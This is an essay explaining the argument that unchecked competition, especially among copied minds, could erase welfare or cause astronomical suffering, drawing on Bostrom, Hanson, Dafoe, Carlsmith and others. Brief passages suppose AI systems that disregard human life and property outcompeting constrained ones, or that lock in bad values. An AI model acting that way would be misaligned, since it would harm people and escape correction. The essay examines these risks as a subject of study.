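# Unchecked Competition, Malthusian Selection and the Risk of Astronomical Suffering

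## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The argument that unchecked competition could fill the future with suffering draws on philosophy, economics and evolutionary theory. It starts from a world in which many agents or civilizations compete for the same resources and no authority governs them. Given enough time, those that copy themselves fastest and take the most resources will make up nearly the whole population. Comfort, leisure, friendship and play use resources. If they use more than they bring back in growth, agents who keep them fall behind agents who give them up. In the worst version of the argument, the remaining agents are conscious, astronomically numerous and miserable.

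The result requires only that agents differ, that their offspring or copies resemble them, and that no one can stop the fastest growers. It can happen even if no one is cruel or wants it.

### The premises

A person can accept one part of the argument and reject the next, so it helps to number the parts.

1. Nothing restrains competition.
2. Numbers grow until resources per mind are near the minimum.
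3. Traits that cost more than they return in growth disappear, welfare among them.
4. The minds that remain can feel.
5. Their lives hold more suffering than happiness.

A separate claim is that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, can prevent this. Someone could accept all five premises and still think treaties could prevent it, or reject the fifth and still want a singleton because a future without welfare seems bad enough to justify one.

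Premise 1 requires more than a multipolar world, which has several independent powers and none able to bind the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines such a world as one where no single agent takes over. The powers in it might still restrain one another by agreement, and then premise 1 would be false. Premises 2 and 3 also need not both be true, because costly traits can dwindle even in a rich population, as the arithmetic below shows. Poverty makes the effect more severe, since an agent with no slack that spends a twentieth of its income on music may be unable to pay for its own upkeep.

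The conclusion depends on all five premises, so small doubts about each add up. If a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

### Where the argument comes from

Premise 2 is the oldest part of the argument. Thomas Malthus, the English political economist, argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Two centuries of rising incomes seemed to have refuted Malthus by the time the economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people could copy their minds like software. Later in the 1990s, Hanson modelled a race to colonize space. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which had circulated in draft since 2001, argued that competition might eliminate everything people care about, and added the claim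 that only a singleton could prevent this. Bostrom did not predict this outcome, but argued that its possibility should shake confidence in progress. In 2014 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", which grouped the Malthusian trap with arms races and tragedies of the commons as cases where people must sacrifice something they value or lose to those who will. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", and complained that Alexander's essay had blurred two different ways of losing.

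### Selection, with numbers

A selection effect is the process by which types that multiply faster come to make up most of a population, whether or not anyone wants this. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. According to the figures he cites, the average Hutterite woman has nine children. The sect has kept growing even though many members leave.

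Even a very small difference in growth rate is enough for one type to dominate a population if the difference lasts. Suppose two types start with equal numbers, and the faster type's growth factor is 1% larger than the slower type's in each generation. After *n* generations there are 1.01ⁿ of the faster type for every one of the slower, so the faster type's share is 1.01ⁿ / (1 + 1.01ⁿ).

| Generations | Faster type per one of the slower | Faster type's share | Slower type's share |
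|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| 500 | 145 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The slower type does not have to shrink for this to happen. If it grows by 2% per generation, then after 1,000 generations it is about 400 million times as numerous as at the start, but makes up only one in 21,000 of the population. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of losing such a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom counts even the second as a disaster, because the winners use up resources the others could have put to better use.

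At 25 years each, 1,000 generations take 25,000 years. Bostrom thinks a population of copied minds could double in days or less, and at one generation a day the same shift would take under three years. The calculation assumes that the 1% gap persists, that offspring keep their parents' type, and that nobody intervenes. Much of the dispute is over these assumptions, since the arithmetic is sound.

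### Poverty, copies and a single authority

A population is in a Malthusian condition when it has grown until resources per individual are close to the minimum for survival and reproduction. For example, suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people at bare subsistence. If a better crop doubles the harvest, everyone eats twice as well for a while. Then more children survive, the population grows to 2,000, and each person is back to the old ration.

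The Malthusian model has a poor recent record for biological humans. Econlib, discussing Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, calls the model a colossal failure for centuries past but says it would finally work once people could copy minds. Bostrom attributes the failure to the fact that humans reproduce slowly and mostly do not want as many children as they could have. Neither limit necessarily applies to a mind that runs on a computer.

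An emulation, or em, is a working computer model of a particular human brain. Its operators can copy it and run it at different speeds. Hanson, who used the word "upload" in 1994, compared the procedure to moving a program to a new machine. Engineers would model each small unit of the brain and the connections between units. If the model were good enough, it would behave as the original person did, even if nobody understood how the brain thinks. Whether it would feel anything is a separate question, and Hanson granted that some people would doubt that it would.

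Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could earn enough to find life worth living. As long as lawyers' wages are above that level, she keeps making copies, and their competition for the same work pushes wages down to it. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of working lawyers are copies of her. A few people like her would be enough to cause this. By assumption, though, the copies are glad to exist. A Malthusian condition concerns people's income and doesn't determine how life feels to them.

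The proposed way out is a singleton, which Bostrom says could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. Suppose a single country taxes the copying of minds to keep wages up. Firms in search of cheap labor move to other countries, and the country's share of the world economy shrinks. A singleton might avoid this problem by setting the tax everywhere. Bostrom wants it to protect eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and do things for enjoyment or meaning, even when this makes them less efficient. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

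### Two ways to lose

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. For example, two rival states each double their arsenals and end up no safer than before, with less to spend on everything else. Both would prefer smaller arsenals, so a credible treaty would fix the problem, though it may be hard to arrange.

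The other problem arises if having good values is a disadvantage in competition. The strategy-stealing assumption is that it isn't, because agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy. Carlsmith, who credits the term to an essay by Paul Christiano, imagines a utilitarian competing with an agent that wants only paperclips. Both can gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when the utilitarian uses them to make happiness and the other agent uses them to make paperclips.

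But some rivals may have strategies that nobody else would want to copy. Carlsmith's main example is the locust, an agent or civilization that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone with a use for the galaxy, including the paperclip maker, would refuse to do this. The locust would gain nothing from a treaty to stop the burning, because it wants to burn things.

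Civilizations in such a race compete for the cosmic commons, the unowned resources in space that go to whoever arrives first. How much the locusts could take depends in part on whether there is a defensive advantage, meaning that technology or geography makes resources much easier to hold than to seize. A peaceful civilization can keep what it reaches if there is such an advantage, but otherwise it may have to arm itself against neighbors that value arming for its own sake.

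### Four outcomes

People who worry about competition often speak of it as destroying value, and the phrase covers at least four different futures.

The mildest future is waste, in which competitors spend matter and energy on haste, weapons or expansion, and fewer good lives exist than could have. In the second, the surviving minds feel nothing, so their great wealth and technical skill are neither good nor bad for anyone. In the third, the survivors are conscious and their lives are tolerable but joyless, with endless dull work and no art, love or jokes. The fourth is misery, in which lives contain more suffering than happiness.

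Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. To show how s-risks differ from other risks, they score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0. On this scale, a universe of unfeeling machines scores 0, the same as an empty one. A universe of miserable minds scores far below 0, and it is the only one of the three that counts as an s-risk.

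So support for the other outcomes does not show that competition would lead to misery, and some of it is reason to doubt that it would. A stronger case that competition eliminates consciousness weakens the case for an s-risk, because a mind that feels nothing cannot suffer.

The founding texts mostly do not predict misery. In 1994, Hanson expected the most successful uploads to be people who value life even when it is hard. He did not think they would become as poor as possible, only that they would lose the "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes one future of minds that feel nothing and another of all work and no play, and it calls the second impoverished but not agonizing.

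*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the book *Superintelligence*, discusses how emulated workers would feel and warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto them. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that tells us little about workers whom selection has shaped for the job. According to *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, Bostrom considers how people now feel about work, whether happiness makes anyone work harder, that selection would probably favor people who like working, and that present sources of unhappiness such as injury would be absent. The summary says it is not obvious whether these workers would enjoy their work.

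The step to misery therefore needs its own support, which Sotala and Gloor try to provide. They point out that nobody can be sure happy minds are the most productive under all conditions. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to work better, competition would fill the world with them. This argument is conditional, so it makes premise 5 possible rather than likely.

### How many minds

Even a modest probability is worth taking seriously because so many minds might exist. Sotala and Gloor cite two estimates. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that 10²⁵ minds could exist around a single star, more than a quadrillion times the present human population. In a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies.

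Combining the two, with ten million galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, gives a total of 10⁴³ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in misery, there would be 10³⁴ miserable minds, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. These figures are not forecasts. They estimate what physics might permit if minds ran on computers and somebody used every star. The point would stand even if the estimate were far too high, since a total 10²⁰ times smaller would still be 10²³ minds.

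With populations of this size, an s-risk does not require premise 5 in full. Sotala and Gloor distinguish between net suffering and astronomical suffering outcomes. In a net suffering outcome, which premise 5 describes, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population lives in hellish conditions, and that fraction alone suffers more than all life in Earth's history. This could happen even in a future where 99.9% of lives went well.

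## The case that only a single world authority can stop selection against welfare

Bostrom made this case in 2004, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and later writers have mostly restated it or applied it to new examples. He begins with people's reasons for trusting evolution, then rejects several easier remedies before arguing for a singleton.

### Whether past progress is evidence

Life on Earth started as simple replicators and has since produced minds, language and science. In the last few centuries, people have become much richer and longer-lived. Many people infer from this that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep producing good outcomes. Bostrom calls this the "Panglossian view", after Pangloss, the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

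One objection is that the record of success so far may reflect luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, long before anyone evolves who can wonder about it. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and looks back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if life almost always succeeded, so seeing it cannot favor either hypothesis. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. It only prevents us from using the bare fact that we got this far as evidence. Finer details of evolutionary history might still be evidence, but he leaves those to other work.

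Bostrom puts more weight on a simpler objection. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. People enjoy play and love because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and what helps reproduction can change. He sets aside sudden disasters such as asteroid impacts and asks whether life could keep getting more complex and capable while losing everything we value about it.

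### The mindless outsourcers

In Bostrom's first scenario, people copy their minds onto computers, and researchers gradually learn to separate single mental abilities into modules and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An uploaded person with accounts to do can do the arithmetic herself or buy time on a module that does it better. Later she faces the same choice about putting her thoughts into words, and eventually she can hire an executive module to scan her goals and run her personal life. Some people would keep doing all this themselves, much as some people today knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

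This process may end with no place for humanlike minds. The economy might consist of single modules, or of vast colonies of them, which Bostrom compares to corporations and states. These are intricate and powerful but, on the usual view, feel nothing beyond what their members feel. A civilization made of such things could be rich and brilliant and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. For Bostrom, the disaster would be that these machines were not conscious. He does not object to minds made of silicon.

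The scenario depends on modules being easy to mix, and Bostrom grants that they may not be. Perhaps a language module works well only with an executive module built to match it, and the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. Economists have studied a similar question since Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on why firms do some work themselves when they could buy it on the market. Bostrom mentions that literature but doesn't review it. He argues that human minds may be the best design only for human brains. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send huge amounts of data between them, he sees no strong reason to expect the same bundle to remain the most efficient. That is enough to cast doubt on the Panglossian view, but it falls well short of showing that human-like minds would disappear, and it leaves open whether consciousness would disappear with them.

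Kaj Sotala took up the outsourcing scenario in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) and compared this sort of competition to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied a virus's genetic material in a test tube. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so those that had lost most of their genes copied fastest and took over. Sotala worried that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might beat those that had one, for much the same reason.

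### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, agents are still conscious but no longer do most of what people do today. Humor, friendship, sport, parenting and philosophy were part of a way of life that once left many descendants. In the future, the fittest agents may be those that do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

People's present freedom from reproductive pressure might be temporary. They now do many things that don't maximize their offspring. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Bostrom's explanation is that human nature is out of equilibrium, because technology has changed faster than our instincts have. In 2009 he added that Malthus would eventually be right if present living conditions stayed as they are.

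A better reply is that play and display are useful. Our Pleistocene ancestors had seemingly useless pastimes too, as do other animals. Biologists explain many such habits as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer big tails get healthy mates. If jokes, dancing and poetry work in the same way, they might survive among far more advanced minds, because those minds would also need to show their quality.

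Bostrom doubts that costly signals would protect welfare. Many of nature's showiest displays attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying wouldn't need. Advanced minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Banks already prefer to see a customer's statements rather than her watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities. Even if costly signals did survive, they might not be good ones. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. Destroying wealth signals status as well as a song does, but it doesn't make the future more worth having.

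### Two remedies

Bostrom briefly considers the argument that we should do nothing because fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. He replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have been fitter, but the outcome would still be bad.

People could intervene either by preventing agents without eudaemonic interests from arising or by changing the conditions so that eudaemonic agents become the fittest. Prevention would require more than accurate copying. Engineers could use error-correcting codes to make copying mistakes extremely rare and check each copied mind against the original before running it, but minds also change when they learn, add new abilities or swap modules, and nobody can foresee all the results. To rule out every dangerous change, a society might have to ban experimentation and enhancement altogether, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable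 in itself.

A worse problem with prevention is that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Even a perfect ban on new types would leave these people free to multiply, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them. He still sees a supporting role for prevention, for example in laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

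The remaining option is to change which traits selection favors. Every society already does this to some extent, because its laws and customs affect who prospers. Bostrom's crudest option is to ban outsourcing, but this would be expensive, since by assumption outsourcing is the best way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing, so that firms would use it only where the gains were largest, and to subsidize minds that keep their own faculties.

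Bostrom wants to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep that total from falling to zero. The policy therefore doesn't need to get rid of all the other agents. Unfeeling robots that own property might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources in total, even as their share fell.

### Why a market might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending could replace taxes and subsidies, with people paying for eudaemonic lives because they value them, as they now pay for concerts and holidays.

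He starts with theft. Property rights are never perfectly secure, and agents that become immensely powerful might rob the rest by force or have the law rewritten in their favor. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gain. Even secure property rights wouldn't protect the cosmic commons, since nobody owns them yet.

Values may also drift. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation lose interest in anything except growth, or have offspring who do, the eudaemonic population will gradually shrink unless as many agents convert in the other direction. Bostrom suggests that uploads could guard against this with safety pacts. Before changing herself, an upload would give someone she trusts, possibly a copy of herself, the power to undo the change if it went wrong.

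The remaining reason is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends her money on something else. This seems to me the weakest of the three reasons, at least for minds that don't age, because an upload who enjoys music is spending on her own pleasure and has no reason to wait for others to contribute. The problem arises for people who care about a future they won't be part of.

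### Selection returns one level up

So far the argument requires only a government with the right tax policy. Bostrom's central step is to argue that an ordinary government would fail.

Suppose one country taxes outsourcing and subsidizes eudaemonic lives, and eudaemonic agents thrive there as a result. The policy holds back the country's most efficient agents and makes it less productive, so a neighboring country without the policy grows faster. Selection now operates between countries as well as between agents, and the countries that protect welfare are at a disadvantage. Over time they shrink in importance, disappear or drop the policy. A bloc of protective countries would face the same problem with rival blocs. Only a power without rivals avoids this problem, because there is no higher level at which selection could penalize it.

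A protective country that can see it will fall behind may cut back on welfare at once to stay competitive, before any rival overruns it. Even if no country does this, Bostrom thinks the whole process might take very little time among uploads, who could reproduce extremely fast.

The discussion under *Superintelligence 18* gives a small example of how hard this step is to avoid. One commenter proposed treating each person and all her copies as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income, so that a unit that made too many copies would impoverish only itself. Another replied that the less efficient units would have to defend their share against units that put more resources into competing through war, hacking, propaganda or politics. The first then assumed a monopoly of force that would keep order between units. The second answered that explaining where that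 monopoly comes from leads back to a singleton.

A milder version of this argument already appears in ordinary politics. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, reports that Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell Congress, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Whether or not the claim was true, this is Bostrom's step on a smaller scale, because it uses a foreign rival as the reason not to regulate at home.

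### Value erosion

The Facebook example comes from Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that builds on Bostrom's paper. Dafoe calls it "value erosion" when people must trade something they value against success in a high-stakes contest, and the pressure to win leads them to give it up. He thinks global economic competition may already be eroding values such as privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he fears that competition could fill the world with organizations, countries or AI systems that lock in bad values.

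This argument is broader than Bostrom's because it covers deliberate choices as well as selection, and the two may differ in how much damage they do. In the simple models of a two-sided race that Dafoe cites, rational players use up perhaps a third or a half of the prize's value and then stop. He warns that real leaders may go much further, out of pride or overconfidence. Selection over many generations may have no such limit, because players who hold something back keep being replaced by players who don't. Dafoe made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025, saying that once one group adopts an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

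Dafoe is less definite than Bostrom about the solution. He thinks strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary, and says building them would be a challenge without historical parallel. He doesn't argue that only a singleton would work.

### What the central step assumes

In extending his argument from one country to the whole world, Bostrom assumes that protecting welfare puts a country at a competitive disadvantage, that this disadvantage builds up over time, and that faster-growing rivals can use their growth to conquer or displace that country.

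Bostrom says that a policy favoring eudaemonic agents is incompatible with maximum productivity, but this may not always be true. Public schools need government funding and still raise productivity. Similarly, if contented minds do better work, a country that looks after them might grow faster than its neighbors.

A reader raised a related objection in 2020, when the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where Bostrom then worked, published an earlier essay by Dafoe. The reader argued that competition often rewards safety, since parents will pay extra for safer baby products. Dafoe replied that competition erodes only the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. An example from the same discussion is seatbelts, which Ford once offered as a $27 option that only 2% of buyers took. So competition threatens only the part of welfare that doesn't help anyone compete, and nobody knows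 how large that part would be.

The usual reason for optimism is that most people's lives have improved enormously over two centuries of fierce competition between nations. Dafoe responds that earlier revolutions are less encouraging, since farming did not obviously improve the lives of those who took it up. He suggests that wages and freedom rose after the industrial revolution because machines needed workers and knowledge economies needed educated ones. Treating citizens well therefore made a country stronger. If AI makes human labor much less valuable, this could stop being true. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why the good record may not last, but it also implies that competition has sometimes favored welfare.

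In the long run, protecting welfare sets a country back far more if it slows growth than if it causes a one-time loss. A country that becomes 10% poorer but keeps the same growth rate as its rival stays 10% poorer. If it instead gives up a tenth of its growth rate, its economy doubles only nine times while the rival's doubles ten times, so a rival that started at the same size ends up twice as large. If the rival grows 3% a year, this takes about 235 years. After a hundred doublings, the rival is about a thousand times as large. If economies of copied minds doubled every month, that would take a little over eight years.

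Growth like this cannot go on forever. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light gains resources far more slowly than a freely copying population can multiply. Once everything within reach has an owner, a faster-growing group can gain resources only by taking them from others.

Conquest has shaped past societies. In *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2009) review theories of how small, simple societies gave way to large, hierarchical ones, and argue that selection through warfare could have produced the change. Their argument supports Bostrom's idea that selection works on whole societies as well as on individuals. But it doesn't show that the losing societies were the ones that spent the most on their members' happiness. They might have lost because they were smaller or worse organized.

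If borders hold, a country that protects welfare might keep its way of life while its share of the world economy shrinks, which would be a loss only in the milder of Bostrom's two senses. Bostrom is skeptical that eudaemonic agents could avoid expropriation for long. Either way, his argument about rival powers gives no reason to think that the winners would suffer, so it doesn't by itself point to an s-risk.

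He also considers a general war in which some eudaemonic agents become safe by allying permanently with the winning side. He treats the winning alliance as a singleton formed more violently.

### How much counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term broadly. A singleton requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The agency need not be a government. It could count as a singleton if every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values. A moral code could enforce itself by telling its followers to favor one another, provided enough people followed it that everyone else found it in their interest to join. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

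If any arrangement that reliably coordinates the whole world counts as a singleton, then only a singleton can do so by definition. This makes the central claim easier to defend and less surprising. The claim is still informative, because partial arrangements leave someone outside, and if Bostrom's assumptions hold, whoever is outside can outgrow the rest. But the argument doesn't establish that we need a world state.

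A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach, because selection could start again between it and them. Even without rivals, a singleton must keep its own population from evolving into something that overthrows it, so it still needs the taxes, subsidies and bans described above, and they have to last. Enforcing them across interstellar distances would be harder, though Bostrom regards this as a technical problem.

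### The dangers of having no rivals

A singleton removes the pressure that might destroy welfare, but it also removes some useful pressures. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it. Its people can emigrate, its neighbors may intervene, and it can learn from societies that are doing better. Bostrom points out that none of this would help people living under a bad singleton. Surveillance and mind control might also let it put down every internal challenge and last forever. He suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard.

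Creating a singleton is itself risky, especially if one country tries to impose it on others that can fight back. Dafoe similarly worries that attempts to end competition between great powers could lead to global totalitarianism.

A cruel singleton might cause astronomical suffering even without competition, which could be reason enough for people whose main concern is suffering to oppose creating one. Bostrom grants that creating a singleton might increase some risks, including that of a permanent worldwide tyranny, but he doesn't weigh them against the two scenarios he describes. Even if only a singleton could avoid disaster, he treats what we should do now as a separate question. His argument is also conditional on evolution heading for one of these scenarios, and he says we have no strong reason to believe it is or isn't.

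### What Bostrom has said since

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long progression from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might speed this up, while cryptography might slow it by making central control harder.

In Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returns to the evolutionary argument from his 2004 paper, but now also considers minds in agony, which matters for s-risks. He expects that owners could adjust an emulated worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated market they would choose whichever mood earned them the most, so we could infer little about how workers felt from their pleasant surroundings.

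People today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a four-point scale in the surveys Bostrom cites. He warns against relying on this, because cheerfulness may have evolved partly to make people popular, in which case people are more cheerful than efficient work requires. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who wishes she had never been born, and whose next break, 49 years away, will be her death. He also imagines emulations working with joyful eagerness in mountaintop palaces, which would take almost no computing power to simulate. He doesn't claim to know which scenario is closer to the truth.

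In that passage he recommends something more modest than a singleton. He wants somebody or something to be able to step in if events go badly, and perhaps a way for minds to end their own existence if life stays worse than death. The power to step in still raises the old difficulty, since whoever holds it must be strong enough to restrain everyone.

A decade later, in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asked what would give life meaning in a world where nobody's work is necessary. The book assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well. That assumption isn't a sign that he has changed his mind about what good governance would require.

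## The case that a competitive world of copied minds would be poor but worth living in

Hanson agrees with Bostrom that free copying would leave most minds poor, but he is much less gloomy about how they would live. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay, he predicted that most of our distant descendants would live near subsistence unless "strong central controls" stopped them from multiplying. Even so, he wrote, they would be "basically happy". He didn't defend that remark in the essay, but he later made a fuller case in the book *The Age of Em* (2016) and in blog posts answering the book's critics.

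### How copying pushes wages down

Once firms can copy a worker, only hardware limits the supply of workers. Competition then drives wages down, as with Hanson's contract lawyer, and they should settle near the cost of running a copy.

Suppose 1,000 accountants each earn $100,000 a year. An emulated accountant does equally good work, and running one costs $10,000 a year in hardware, power and cooling. For simplicity, suppose clients always spend $100 million a year on accounting, so the wage is that sum divided by the number of accountants.

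| Accountants | Yearly wage | Yearly profit on one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | about $90,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | about $40,000 |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | none |

Copying stops at 10,000 accountants, because any further copy would cost more than it earned. If human accountants need $30,000 a year to live on, they will have left the trade by then and copies will have replaced them. If clients bought much more accounting as it got cheaper, there would be more copies at the end, but each would still earn $10,000. If the price of hardware halved, copying would resume until there were 20,000 accountants earning $5,000 each.

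All this assumes that people who are willing to be copied compete with each other. In 1994 Hanson noted that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep prices up and recover the cost of training. Such an agreement stops working once a second family learns the same trade.

In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have become emulations and engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. In the example, that means wages of up to $40,000. This part of his argument is ordinary economics and is hard to fault if copying is cheap and unrestricted.

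Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. AI has advanced much faster than that, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage mechanism would work for any worker that people can copy, but his claims about how the workers would feel assume they are copies of humans.

### Life in the emulation economy

Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages. The originals would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medalists or heads of state. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and thinks copies would trust their clans more than people now trust their families.

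In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. They might work 12 hours of subjective time a day, which would take about 43 seconds on a human clock. Since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, an old worker could retire cheaply by slowing down. A retiree running at human speed would need only a thousandth of a typical worker's hardware.

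Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires when its task is done, often after an hour or so. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well for one night and is then copied in that rested state again and again. Each copy operates until it gets tired, then the hospital deletes it and starts a fresh one, so no copy ever needs to sleep. Hanson thinks spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learns is usually lost.

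Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death. In 1994 he compared it to forgetting a party because you were too drunk, and predicted that people who felt this way would multiply while those who dreaded it would not. But selection would favor this attitude whether or not it was correct, so its popularity among ems would not be evidence for it.

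Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He bases this on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in machines, and on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan (2016), an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, calls the estimate the book's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and scarce resources to slow everything down, and would be amazed if growth even doubled. Hanson points out in his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, that the same argument could have been used to rule out the earlier jumps. However, it is hard to predict a third jump from only two.

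Slower growth wouldn't necessarily help the workers. Suppose there were only enough hardware for 5,000 accountants. The wage would stay at $20,000, but copies would bid up the rent on machines until it was near $20,000 too. The owners of the hardware would get the extra rent. Hanson expects many of those owners to be biological humans, who would all have to retire but would collectively be rich.

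Hanson thinks this era might last only a year or two by human clocks, though that is a thousand years or more for a typical em, and he says he doesn't know what would follow. Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that the book's analysis will be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they don't.

### Why these lives might be worth having

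People often ask Hanson why he isn't horrified by trillions of copied minds on subsistence wages. He answers in *Lift Up Your Eyes* that most lives in poor societies are well worth living, with plenty of joy, though less than in rich ones. He cites a survey in which the five happiest nations were Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. This is weak evidence about subsistence, since most people in Mexico and Puerto Rico live well above it. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that poor people do not share the romantic view of poverty. But they might be very dissatisfied and still be glad to be alive, which is all Hanson's claim requires.

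He also thinks poverty would be easier for an em to bear. A virtual world need not have hunger, sickness, dirt or exhaustion, and its surroundings could be beautiful at little cost. Poor people in rich countries suffer partly from their low status, which would matter less where nearly everyone was poor.

Competition itself might limit how badly ems lived. In 1994 Hanson described a subsistence limit, the living standard below which a worker's output would fall too far to cover even her reduced expenses. Any rest and comfort she needed to work well would therefore be part of her running cost. In the book he expects ems to be mindful, agreeable and rarely neurotic, because people with those traits are more productive today. That evidence comes from free human workers in fairly comfortable jobs, so applying it to ems is an extrapolation, though ems would at least have human brains.

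The remaining reason is that ems consent to being copied. An em who agrees to be copied at a low wage presumably thinks the copy's life will be worth living. Hanson compares her to parents who give up money and leisure to have children. She would rather have many poorer copies than one richer one, so in his view the fall in income per copy isn't a loss to her.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because selection would favor willingness to be copied, whatever the reason. A woman who hated her work but accepted copying out of duty or a fear of death would multiply just as one who loved it would. Hanson himself expected lenders to look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values. He also thought somebody would try to reshape ems' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, if it worked, though he suspected this wouldn't be necessary because human values already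 vary so much.

A worse possibility in the same article is that thieves could steal a single copy of someone, make millions more, and torture them into working in hidden places. Hanson expects ems to be somewhat paranoid about this. In the book he says ems would usually have a right to suicide, but a stolen copy couldn't rely on it. An em economy could therefore be good for most of its members and still contain an enormous amount of suffering.

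### Caplan on slavery

Caplan thinks most ems would effectively be slaves. He asks why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and why they wouldn't threaten the copies with pain. Hanson had argued in the book that pain is probably a poor way to motivate skilled workers, since modern employers almost never use it. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan says fear of execution made them work hard.

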